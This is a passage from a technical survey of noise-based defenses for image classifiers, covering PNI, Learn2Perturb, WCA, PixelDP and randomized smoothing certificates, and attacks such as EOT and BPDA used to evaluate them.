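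The noise remained after training only when the loss included attacked pictures. In adversarial training, the designer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting pictures correctly. Rakin and colleagues gave clean and attacked pictures equal weight in the loss. Reducing the noise then lowers the loss on clean pictures but raises it on attacked ones, so α need not fall to zero. In the first five layers, α ended between 0.05 and 0.77, while in the other fifteen it stayed at or below 0.033. Accuracy was 84.9% on clean pictures and 45.9% under PGD, compared with 39.1% under PGD for adversarial training without noise.

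Training also had to use attacks generated with the network's noise switched on. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off to generate the attacks, α rose to 5.9 in one layer and fell to 0.006 or less in all the others, and accuracy under PGD was 18.1%.

They also switched off the noise in the trained PNI network and attacked it again. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 45.9% to 31.5%, well below that of plain adversarial training. The weights alone were therefore less robust, and the gain depended on noise during the attack. The noise could produce such a gain by weakening the effect of the attacker's change, or merely by making the gradient harder to follow. Rakin and colleagues argued against the second explanation, partly because accuracy stopped falling after about 40 attack steps even when the attack continued to 100.

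A learned α is not clearly better than one chosen by hand. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compared PNI with manually tuned noise layers, using adversarial training for both. The manually tuned layers did better in most cases.

Even if α stays large, PNI does not bound the sensitivity. Rakin and colleagues also tested noise on layer outputs, and a simple case of this kind shows the problem. Let g turn the number x from the first example into sixteen numbers, eight copies of x and eight of −x. For x = ±1, these have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so with α = 1 each receives noise of level 1. If h reverses the sign of the last eight and averages all sixteen, the signal is still x but the noise falls to 1/4, with no change to α or the tensor's standard deviation. The sensitivity of g has risen from 1 to 4, because all sixteen outputs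 change by as much as x does. PixelDP's restriction prevents this, since it would force g to scale each copy down to x/4.

### Rewarding larger noise

Later methods add a loss term that rewards noise. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, observed that PNI's noise keeps shrinking during training, even when the training is adversarial. They gave every entry in a layer's output its own noise level θ. Training alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed. The loss for the noise update includes a reward proportional to √θ, which fades over the course of training, and θ is kept above a set minimum.

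The floor is an absolute number, so it prevents the collapse that Rakin and colleagues saw. Training can still cancel the noise in the older way, because the step that updates the weights can make them larger in the layers before the noise. Learn2Perturb also uses adversarial training, which may discourage this growth but does not limit it.

Other methods reward the randomness of the noise more directly. SE-SNN (Yu and co-authors, 2021) adds a term that increases the entropy of the noise, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) maximises the variance of each noisy feature. Neither quantity measures protection, because multiplying both the noise and the output of g by a constant c > 1 adds no protection but raises the variance by a factor of c² and the entropy by ln c for every feature.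 Unless something else limits the scale of g, the whole increase in reward can come from this scaling.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, started from a bound that does include sensitivity. They add noise just before the final linear layer. With two classes, that layer computes a single score by taking a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, and the sign of the score decides the label. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each feature's noise and how the noise on different features varies together, then the noise in the score has standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Let B be the most by which an attack can change the score of the network without noise. The attack can then raise the probability of a wrong answer by at most

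B / √(2π · wᵀΣw)

This follows because shifting a Gaussian by B moves at most B times its peak density across the decision boundary, and the peak density is 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If B is σ/2, the bound is 0.20, which agrees with the total variation distance for that ratio.

The method, WCA, trains the network to enlarge the denominator. It rewards noise aligned with the final layer's weights, so the noise on different features has to be correlated. The loss does not limit B, which depends on the whole network. The reward also grows if w becomes longer, so Eustratiadis and colleagues penalise large values in the final layer and in the covariance matrix. These penalties do not limit the feature extractor, which comes before the noise, so it can still grow.

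WCA, trained only on clean images, had a reported accuracy of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the same budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 55.9% with independent noise on each feature, and 53.2% with a hard limit on the size of the weights and the covariance in place of the penalty.

One of their tests gives reason for doubt. Under a stronger version of PGD, accuracy fell from 93.2% on clean images to 73.2% at a budget of 1/255, but then only to 69.7% at 16/255. If the attack could use its budget, a sixteenfold increase should have lowered accuracy far more.

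### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

In the first re-evaluation of PNI, Jeddi and colleagues attacked it with PGD, averaging the gradient over 80 noise draws at each step. PNI still had an accuracy of 48.7%, close to its best results under ordinary PGD.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, who developed WCA, later got very different results for both PNI and WCA. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), they averaged gradients over 16 slightly shifted copies of the picture as well as over 16 noise draws. The table gives the accuracy of four defenses on CIFAR-10, all with an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255.

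| Defense | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

For PNI, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy much more than 10 steps did, which contradicts the plateau that Rakin and colleagues had reported. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained all the models, so they tested a different copy of the network, and they warn that their accuracies may differ from the published ones. Still, the large drops suggest that much of the apparent robustness came from stopping attacks before they had found the right direction.

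These results are consistent with the argument about sensitivity but do not prove it. None of the four methods bounds the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, and all four lost a large part of their reported robustness. But the re-evaluation did not measure how much that sensitivity had grown during training, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from that growth rather than from other weaknesses. WCA also kept 37.6% without any adversarial training, although its feature extractor was as unrestricted as the others.

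### Noise shaped by the network's own responses

Work inspired by neuroscience takes another approach to the growth of g. Neurons in the visual cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and some researchers think the pattern of this variation is useful. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested a similar idea in small image classifiers. They train a network without noise, then feed it clean and altered versions of the training pictures, record how each alteration changes the output of a chosen layer, and compute the covariance of these changes. Finally, they add Gaussian noise with that covariance at the layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on clean pictures.

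Freezing prevents g from growing in response to the noise. Δ keeps its value from the first round of training. That value may be large, but retraining cannot raise it to cancel the noise. The total variance of the noise is also fixed, so the versions that Preble and colleagues compare differ only in the direction of the noise.

Their main tests use Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With noise after the second layer and an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 54% with the full covariance, 37% with the same variances but no correlations, and 26% with equal, independent noise on every output. The advantage of the full covariance depends on the layer. With noise after the first layer, accuracy was 49% with the full covariance, 56% with unequal variances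 but no correlations, and 50% with equal, independent noise.

The second-layer result makes sense when the shift is measured relative to the noise. Suppose an attack shifts the layer's output by 2 along one of two directions, and the designer has a total variance of 4 to divide between them. Equal noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 in each direction, so the shift is 1.41 standard deviations. Putting a variance of 3.6 in the attacked direction reduces the shift to 1.05 standard deviations. But this leaves a variance of 0.4 in the other direction, where a shift of the same length would be 3.2 standard deviations. The covariance does not provide a certificate because it describes the shifts in a sample, not the largest possible shift.

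Preble and colleagues also derived the covariance from pictures with plain Gaussian noise instead of adversarial changes. Against AutoPGD, this worked nearly as well at a budget of 0.04 (69% compared with 72%) and better at 0.18 (33% compared with 25%). This is easy to explain if g is linear, because noise on the picture then reaches the layer with exactly this covariance. Adding noise with that covariance at the layer therefore has the same effect, up to a constant factor, as adding noise to the picture. The layer in their network is not linear, and they average the covariance over many pictures, so the match is only approximate. To the extent that it holds, hidden noise has the main advantage of noise on the input, which is that any direction in which g amplifies a change to the picture also receives more noise.

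## Where to add the noise and how to bound the sensitivity there

PixelDP's guarantee holds wherever the noise layer is, because everything after the noise is post-processing. The position determines how much of the network belongs to g, and therefore how hard it is to find a good bound on Δ. Lécuyer and colleagues discuss adding noise to the image, after the first layer, deeper in the network, and inside a small separate network that runs before the classifier.

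### On the picture or after the first layer

When the designer adds noise to the picture itself, g is the identity function, and Δ is 1 for attacks measured in the 1-norm or the 2-norm. Attacks measured in the infinity-norm are harder to cover because PixelDP sets the noise from the change in g's output in the 1-norm or the 2-norm, and a change to all n values can be √n times larger in the 2-norm than in the infinity-norm. With Gaussian noise, Δ for these attacks is therefore about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 518 for a picture in Inception's input format.

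Most image classifiers begin with a convolution, which slides a small filter over the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. This is linear, so one can write it as a matrix and use the rules from the first section. Suppose the layer has a single filter that adds up the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 square. If the attacker changes one pixel by t, nine outputs each change by t, so the layer's output changes by 9t in the 1-norm and 3t in the 2-norm. Against 1-norm attacks, Δ is therefore 9 for Laplace noise and 3 for Gaussian noise. If the attacker raises every pixel by t, every output away from the edges rises by 9t, so against 2-norm attacks Δ is close to 9 for Gaussian noise.

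PixelDP rescales the layer so that the relevant Δ is at most 1, but the choice of noise still matters. Lécuyer and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise after the first convolution of a CIFAR-10 network, with attacks measured in the 1-norm. When they built the network for attacks of size 0.1, it correctly classified 90.5% of clean pictures with Laplace noise and 88.9% with Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy at radius 0.19 was 73% with Laplace noise and 65.4% with Gaussian noise. When they built it for attacks of size 0.3, which meant adding more noise, certified accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher with Gaussian noise.

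For infinity-norm attacks on a linear layer, finding the exact Δ takes a lot of computation, because the worst attack pushes every input value up or down by the full budget and finding it requires searching all combinations of signs. Lécuyer and colleagues instead bound Δ from above in two ways, by √n times the largest singular value and by √m times the largest 1-norm of a row, where m is the number of outputs. For the two-number layer in the first section, these bounds are 9.5 and 12.7, and the true value is 9.5. The gap can be much wider in larger layers. Lécuyer and colleagues concluded that a practical defense against infinity-norm attacks would need tighter bounds.

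### Deeper in the network

If g consists of several layers, an attack passes through each in turn, so the sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the layers' sensitivities. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, has a sensitivity of 1 and does not increase the product. But five layers with a bound of 2 each give a bound of 2⁵, or 32, and even a bound of 1.1 per layer grows to about 117 over fifty layers.

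The true sensitivity may be far lower than the product of the layers' sensitivities, because successive layers may stretch different directions most. For example, suppose layers 1, 3 and 5 double the first of two numbers and halve the second, while layers 2 and 4 halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a Δ of 2, so the product is 32. But layer 2 undoes layer 1, and layer 4 undoes layer 3, so the five layers together have a Δ of 2. Calibrating the noise to 32 adds sixteen times as much as the guarantee requires. With σ fixed at 0.5 and a label that wins by 0.9 to 0.1, the exact certificate of Cohen and colleagues would be 0.32 with the true sensitivity and 0.02 with the product.

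Lécuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early, so that few layers enter the bound.

### Skip connections and normalisation

The guarantee requires h's output to depend on the picture only through the noisy values. Many modern networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers and add it to their output. A block of this kind computes x + F₂(F₁(x)), where F₁ and F₂ are layers. If the designer adds the noise between F₁ and F₂, x still reaches the rest of the network without noise. Training could then shrink the weights of F₂ towards zero, which would remove the noise and leave an undefended classifier.

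Adding the noise after the sum solves this problem, but Δ must then cover both paths. If F₂(F₁(x)) has a sensitivity of 1, the sum can have a sensitivity of 2, because the changes along the two paths may point in the same direction. Five such blocks give the bound of 32. When PixelDP adds the noise after a residual network's first convolution, all the skip connections start from noisy values, so none of them bypasses the noise.

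Normalisation layers cause a different problem because their sensitivity can depend on the picture. Image standardisation, for example, subtracts the average of a picture's pixel values and divides by their standard deviation. The division multiplies an attacker's change by 4 if the standard deviation is 0.25, and by 100 if it is 0.01, as in an almost uniformly grey picture. The sensitivity has no upper limit unless the designer sets a minimum for the divisor. Lécuyer and colleagues removed this step from their networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and the undefended networks also became more accurate without it.

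Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output using its mean and spread over a batch of training pictures. Lécuyer and colleagues doubted that one could usefully bound its sensitivity. At prediction the network normally uses stored averages, so batch normalisation scales each channel by a fixed factor that one can calculate. During training, however, it counteracts PixelDP's restriction on g. If the designer divides a layer's weights by 5 to reduce Δ, the spread of its output also falls by a factor of 5, and batch normalisation scales it back up. Neither kind of normalisation affects the guarantee if it comes after the noise layer.

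### A separate auto-encoder

An auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Lécuyer and colleagues put a noise layer inside one and placed the auto-encoder in front of an existing classifier. The classifier receives a reconstruction computed from noisy values, so the whole classifier is post-processing.

Lécuyer and colleagues used this arrangement to obtain certificates for an ImageNet classifier, a pre-trained Inception-v3 network, without training it from scratch. The encoder has three convolutional layers, with the noise after the first. After training the auto-encoder, they froze its weights and trained Inception for another 20,000 steps to adapt it to the reconstructions. The designer has to bound the sensitivity of only the first convolution, and Inception's depth and batch normalisation don't affect that bound. The auto-encoder is also much smaller than Inception,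 so it trains much faster.

### One noise layer or many

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2017) adds Gaussian noise before every convolution, with one noise level for the input image and another for all the inner layers. The method uses the noise in both training and prediction and averages the scores over several runs, though accuracy stopped improving after about ten runs. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Liu, Cheng and colleagues reported 86.1% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack of limited size, compared with 48% for the best earlier defense and less than 10% for the undefended network.

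Liu and colleagues explain the result partly as regularisation. For small σ, training with noise adds a penalty to the loss equal to σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise. They treat this as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. But second derivatives measure how quickly the slope changes, so the penalty is zero for a loss that rises in a straight line, however steep the line, and therefore does not bound Δ.

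Lécuyer and colleagues reply, on the basis of post-processing, that one calibrated noise layer is enough. Further noise layers cannot weaken the guarantee and can strengthen it. For example, suppose the picture receives Gaussian noise of level 0.2, a layer rotates the result without stretching it, and a second noise layer adds Gaussian noise of level 0.1. The rotation does not change the distribution of the first noise, so the two add up to Gaussian noise of level √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. A single noise layer at that level would protect the network equally well.

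In a real network, the layers in between are not rotations, and it is hard to prove how much the later noise contributes. But the first noise in Random Self-Ensemble is added to the picture, where Δ is 1. Cohen and colleagues' argument holds even when the rest of the classifier is random, so it gives this defense a certificate that Liu and colleagues did not claim. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the picture and expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.26.

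Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, derive a certificate from noise added to both the picture and a hidden layer. They treat the two additions as successive randomised steps and combine them with the composition theorem of differential privacy. Their noise also protects the privacy of the training data, so they calibrate it to the sensitivity of the training loss, which measures the effect of replacing one training example. This sensitivity is at most d(β + 2), where d is the number of input values and β the number of neurons in the hidden layer. It is different from Δ, which concerns small changes to the picture being classified.

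The experiments on placement favour noise in every layer. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Adam Dziedzic and Sanjay Krishnan attacked VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack in the 2-norm. They compared four arrangements:

- noise of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before each of the others;
- noise of 0.2 before the first convolution only;
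- noise of 0.3 before the first convolution only;
- noise of 0.1 before the inner convolutions only.

The network with noise before every convolution was the most robust. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that noise in a single layer, as in PixelDP, is ineffective in practice.

This comparison did not hold the total amount of noise constant, so it does not contradict the theory. If every layer of VGG-16 were a rotation, noise of 0.2 on the picture and 0.1 before each of the other twelve convolutions would combine to 0.4, more than in either of the networks with noise on the picture alone. The network with noise only in its inner layers had no limit on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, so training could have cancelled part of the noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found evidence that the noise made gradients harder to follow, since averaging gradients over ten noise draws lowered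 the accuracy of the network with noise in every layer by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD. The experiment therefore shows which arrangement best resisted a particular attack, but it does not test the argument for using one layer, which concerns what a designer can prove.

They also tried adding noise to the weights. A noise level of 0.01 barely reduced accuracy but added no robustness. At 0.02, a network trained without noise did no better than random guessing. Training with the noise made a level of 0.07 usable and the network more robust, though less accurate on clean images.

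### Noise on learned features

Prediction with a noisy network is slow because it requires many runs. If the noise is added late in the network, the layers before it need to run only once per image. Suppose those layers account for three quarters of the computation. With 1,000 noise draws, adding noise to the image takes 1,000 full runs, while adding it after those layers takes the equivalent of about 251.

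This requires keeping Δ small over many layers. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* builds g from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the 2-norm of their input, as a rotation does. The network uses GroupSort rather than ReLU, because ReLU sets negative values to zero and so loses part of the signal. GroupSort sorts the numbers within small groups, which changes their order but not their values. Every layer then has a bound of 1, so the product of the bounds is 1 at any depth, and a certified radius for the features is also a certified radius for the picture.

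The paper also proves that multiplying the encoder by a constant does not improve the certificate, which agrees with the rescaling argument from the second section. In the experiments, smoothing the features took far less computation than smoothing the image but gave slightly worse certificates. Orthogonal layers are one possible reason, since they restrict what the encoder can learn.

### Bounding the whole network

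PixelDP does not restrict the layers after the noise, but a certificate can also use a bound on those layers. Suppose the noise is added to the image, and let M be the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores, which is the most any score can change per unit change in the input. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines M with the noise level to bound the slope of the expected score.

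The proof pairs each noise draw with its mirror image in the plane at right angles to the attack. If the noise has a component z in the direction of the attack, the two mirrored points are 2|z| apart. The score at one point can differ from the score at the other by at most 2M|z|, because of the Lipschitz constant, and by at most 1, because scores lie between 0 and 1. Averaging the smaller of these limits over all draws shows that the slope of the expected score is at most

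M · (2Φ(1/(2Mσ)) − 1)

| M | Limit from the network alone | Limit from noise alone, σ = 0.5 | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The combined limit is never worse than either of the others, but it is a real improvement only when M is small. It doesn't help with an ordinary deep network, whose provable M may be in the thousands.

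If the top two expected scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker must close a gap of 0.8. For M = 1, the combined limit certifies a radius of 0.8/(2 × 0.68), or 0.59. The exact certificate of Cohen and colleagues doesn't use M, but it gives a larger radius of 0.64 because it accounts for how the slope must flatten when a score is close to 0 or 1. The 2025 paper *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* therefore builds the Lipschitz constant into that certificate.

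A small M also limits the variance of the score across noise draws, which is at most M²σ² by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. For M = σ = 0.5 this bound is about 0.06, whereas the variance of an arbitrary score between 0 and 1 can be as high as 0.25. A quarter as many draws then give the same precision.

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) claim that their whole randomised network, HyCAS, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. HyCAS replaces each convolution with a block of three parallel streams. Each stream applies convolutions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and multiplies the results by random factors between 1 and 2, which they call attention noise. If the bound of 2 holds for the whole network, an attack smaller than a quarter of the gap between its top two outputs cannot change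 the label.

For a stream with one convolution and one set of random factors, the bound of 2 is correct if the factors do not depend on the picture. The proof for the whole block wrongly assumes that merging the streams with separate weights for each channel cannot raise the Lipschitz constant. If one stream copies its input x into channel 1, another copies it into channel 2, and the weights select each stream where it is active, then each stream has a constant of 1 but the merged output (x, x) has a constant of √2. With three streams, merging can raise the constant by a factor of up to √3. The proof also leaves out another random factor of up to 2, which the main formula for the block applies after the merger. With both corrections, the bound for a block is about 6.9 instead of 2.

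Dhar and colleagues also write that any network made by stacking these blocks keeps a constant of 2. This does not follow from the bound for one block, since five blocks with a constant of 2 each could give 32. Their training algorithm therefore multiplies the last layer by 2 divided by the product of the block bounds. This reduces the constant to 2, if the block bounds are correct, but shrinks the gap between the outputs in the same proportion. In a five-block network, a gap of 8 becomes 0.5, and the certified radius is 0.5/(2 × 2), or 0.125. Without the rescaling, the radius would be 8/(2 × 32), which is also 0.125, so the rescaling makes the claim about the constant true without making the network more robust.

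The proof also requires the random factors to be independent of the picture, but an appendix describes a procedure that computes attention maps from the current features and then adds noise to them. Suppose the procedure multiplies a feature h by 1 + (h − 9.5) for h between 9.5 and 10.5. The factor stays between 1 and 2, but the slope of the product at h = 10 is 11.5 because changing h also changes the factor.

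It matters whether the claim holds, because some of the reported certificates appear to depend on it. For each picture, the certification algorithm returns the larger of two radii, one from ordinary randomised smoothing and one from the Lipschitz constant. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, ordinary smoothing cannot certify a radius above 0.95. Dhar and colleagues report 36.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 with that noise level, so this figure presumably comes from the Lipschitz certificate.

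Choosing the larger radius also creates a difficulty because the two radii belong to different classifiers, which may disagree. Suppose the Lipschitz certificate gives label A a radius of 0.5 and smoothing gives label B a radius of 0.45, so the algorithm returns A with a radius of 0.5. A change of size 0.1, which is within that radius, could lower the first radius to 0.4 and raise the second to 0.55, and the algorithm would then return B.

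### Noise chosen for each picture

A single noise level does not suit every picture. A picture far from any decision boundary would keep its label under heavy noise and could receive a large certificate, but a borderline picture could lose its label under the same noise. A fixed σ also limits the certified radius, as in the example of 0.95, and certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at that limit. Several methods therefore choose σ separately for each picture.

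Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that these methods' certificates were not justified. The usual proof compares the scores of the clean and attacked pictures under the same noise. If σ depends on the picture, an attacker who changes the picture also changes σ, so the distributions of the two noisy pictures differ in width as well as position.

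In high dimensions, even a small difference in the noise's width σ matters. If a picture has n values, the squared 2-norm of the noise has mean nσ² and standard deviation √(2n)·σ². Raising σ by a small fraction s therefore shifts the squared norm by about s√(2n) standard deviations. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √(2n) is about 78, so a 1% change in σ shifts it by 0.8 standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then about 0.30, even if they have the same centre, and a 5% change raises it to about 0.95. For a picture in Inception's input format, a 1% change shifts the squared norm by more than seven standard deviations. These shifts matter because a certificate must hold for any h, including one that responds to the size of the noise.

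Súkeník and colleagues concluded that σ may vary only slowly with the picture, in relative terms, and more slowly the more values the picture has. Under this restriction, they derived a valid certificate and tested one rule for choosing σ on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The rule reduced some of the problems of a fixed σ, but they considered further improvement necessary. The same restriction applies to defenses that choose a noise level for each picture and then clean the picture with a diffusion model.

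*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* avoids the restriction by basing each choice on noisy results instead of the clean picture. The classifier looks at the picture in several steps, and the designer fixes the ratio of sensitivity to noise for each step in advance, so the formula for repeated looks from the second section still applies.

The noise in a later step can still adapt to the picture. For example, the first step might locate the object, and the second might discard the background before adding its noise. If the second step keeps 768 of the picture's 3,072 values, an infinity-norm attack of size t can change them by at most √768·t in the 2-norm, or about 28t, instead of about 55t for the whole picture. The second step then needs half as much noise for the same ratio of sensitivity to noise. The attacker can influence which values are kept only through the first step's noisy output, and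 the certificate already accounts for that influence.

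## Attacks that average over the noise

Noise in a network hampers an attacker in two ways. It smooths the network's response to changes in the image, which is the effect a certificate measures. It also changes the loss gradient on every run, so an attacker who follows the gradient from a single run is partly following random variation. Averaging the gradient over many noise draws removes this randomness but not the smoothing.

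### Expectation over transformation

The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Anish Athalye and co-authors introduced in 2017 for physical objects. A camera may see an object from many angles and in different light, so an adversarial pattern on the object has to fool the classifier on average across these conditions. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied the method to randomised defenses by averaging over the defense's random draws in the same way. They assume a white-box attacker.

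Let loss(x, Z) be the network's loss on the picture x when the noise takes the value Z. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss, E[loss(x, Z)]. If the distribution of Z does not depend on the picture and the loss has no jumps, then

∇E[loss(x, Z)] = E[∇loss(x, Z)]

The attacker can therefore run the network m times with fresh noise, compute the gradient each time and average the results. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, one step of PGD with EOT is

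x ← Π(x + a · sign((1/m) · Σ ∇loss(x, Zⱼ)))

The sum runs over the m draws, a is the step size, sign replaces each coordinate with +1 or −1, and Π projects the picture onto the set allowed by the attack budget. With m = 1, this is ordinary PGD on a noisy network.

An attack with k steps and m noise draws per step needs k × m gradients. With 100 steps and 30 draws, that is 3,000 gradients for each picture, 30 times as many as ordinary PGD needs for the same number of steps. Researchers do not usually limit a white-box attacker's computing time, but k × m allows a fair comparison between attacks that divide their gradients differently between steps and draws.

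Whether the attacker averages scores or gradients of the loss also matters. Suppose the correct label scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on another, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the score. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score divided by minus the score, so the first draw gets a weight of about 1.1 and the second a weight of 100. The average gradient then depends almost entirely on the second draw, which the network already gets wrong. If the defense averages scores before it chooses a label, as PixelDP does, the attacker can avoid this problem by averaging the scores before computing the loss. Athalye and colleagues wrote EOT as an average of the network's outputs, while many later evaluations average the gradients of the loss.

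### How many draws an attacker needs

If the gradient with respect to one pixel value varies between draws with a mean 0.1 times its standard deviation, averaging m draws leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √m. If the average is roughly Gaussian, its sign is right with probability Φ(0.1√m), which is 0.54 for one draw, 0.71 for 30, 0.84 for 100 and 0.95 for about 270.

The attacker does not need every sign to be right. If all pixel values have gradients like this one, a step based on one draw achieves 8% of the increase in expected loss that a step with every sign correct would. This rises to 42% with 30 draws and 68% with 100.

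The number of possible draws does not appear in this calculation. A defense may choose among billions of random transformations, but the attacker needs only a sample large enough to estimate an average, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample in a larger country. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn designers about this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An attacker can often find a change that works on a moderate number of draws and also works on new ones.

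Taking many small steps averages the noise in much the same way. Suppose the attacker uses one draw per step and moves the pixel value by a each time. Each step goes the right way with probability 0.54, so the average gain is 0.08a per step. After 1,000 steps the expected gain is 80a, with a standard deviation of about 32a, so the probability that the value has moved the right way overall is about 0.99.

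This works only if the budget is large enough for the steps to add up. When the pixel value reaches the edge of the budget, the projection discards any further movement outwards, and a few steps in the wrong direction then undo the earlier gains. The table shows how often the pixel value is on the right side of its starting point late in a long attack, assuming the gradient's mean and standard deviation stay the same throughout.

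| Step size | One draw per step | Ten draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the budget | 62% | 88% |
| an eighth of the budget | 77% | 98% |
| a fortieth of the budget | over 99% | over 99% |

An attacker who takes large steps gains a lot from averaging over the noise within each step. If the steps are small and numerous enough, ordinary PGD already averages over the noise across steps. The two approaches are not fully interchangeable in a real network, because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

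### When averaging pays

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether attackers need EOT to defeat randomised defenses. They began with a defense that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, they compared two attacks that each used 50 gradients. One took 50 steps with one random draw per step, and the other took ten steps with five draws per step. Both fooled the classifier on every picture, and the targeted versions of both succeeded on 99%.

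Gao and colleagues then re-attacked five defenses that other researchers had broken with EOT, using one draw per step. After they adjusted the step size and the number of steps, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures. In one case it needed 200 gradients, while the original attack had used 30,000. They concluded that most of these defenses had too little randomness to stop even an attack designed for deterministic networks.

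Averaging began to matter when the noise was stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, and judged each attack by a majority vote over 500 predictions. At σ = 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, attacks with EOT beat ordinary PGD whenever both used the same number of gradients. Targeted attacks with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

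The step size may explain part of this difference. Gao and colleagues reported results for steps of 2/255 and 4/255, which are a quarter and a half of the budget. With steps this large, one draw per step averages the noise poorly over time, so a much smaller step might have narrowed the gap. Gao and colleagues also note that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit from EOT, because reaching one particular label requires a more precise gradient.

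These results do not make EOT unnecessary, but they change what one can infer when it succeeds. If an evaluator breaks a defense with 30 draws per step and never tries a single draw, readers may conclude that the noise was a serious obstacle when it was hardly one. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the standard attacks first, to find the weakest attacker who can break the defense.

### Transformations without a useful gradient

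EOT relies on a useful gradient from each draw, which some networks do not provide. In the step-function example from the first section, with g(x) = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the expected score has a slope of 0.40. But the output is flat on any single draw, so every gradient is zero, and so is their average. The gradient of the expectation differs from the expectation of the gradient here because h has a jump.

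For Gaussian noise, an attacker can estimate the slope from the outputs alone:

slope of the expected score = E[h(g(x) + Z) · Z] / σ²

If high scores tend to occur when Z is positive, raising g(x) raises the expected score. In the example, this formula gives the correct value of 0.40. It works for any h, but it usually takes many more draws than averaging gradients.

Many defenses put an operation without a useful gradient in front of the network, such as rounding the pixel values or compressing the picture. Athalye and colleagues call the result shattered gradients, and they developed the backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack these defenses. The attacker uses the real operation on the forward pass, but replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass to compute the gradient. Since most of these operations return a picture close to the original, the simplest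 replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest quarter, so that 0.40 becomes 0.50. The true gradient is zero, because a small change to 0.40 does not change the rounded value. If the loss rises by 2 per unit at 0.50, BPDA uses a gradient of 2 and the attacker raises the pixel value. When the pixel value passes 0.625, the rounded value jumps to 0.75 and the loss goes up.

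The attacker must keep the real operation on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. Even when done correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. If the operation is also random, the attacker combines the two methods by drawing the random parameters, running the real operation forwards and the approximation backwards, and averaging the gradients over the draws.

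A poor gradient approximation can make a weak defense look strong. Suppose an operation swaps two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the loss is the first value the network receives minus the second. The loss is then x₂ − x₁, so the attacker should raise x₂ and lower x₁. An attacker who treats the swap as the identity function when computing the gradient will do the opposite. Averaging over more draws does not correct this, because the error is systematic and averaging reduces only random error.

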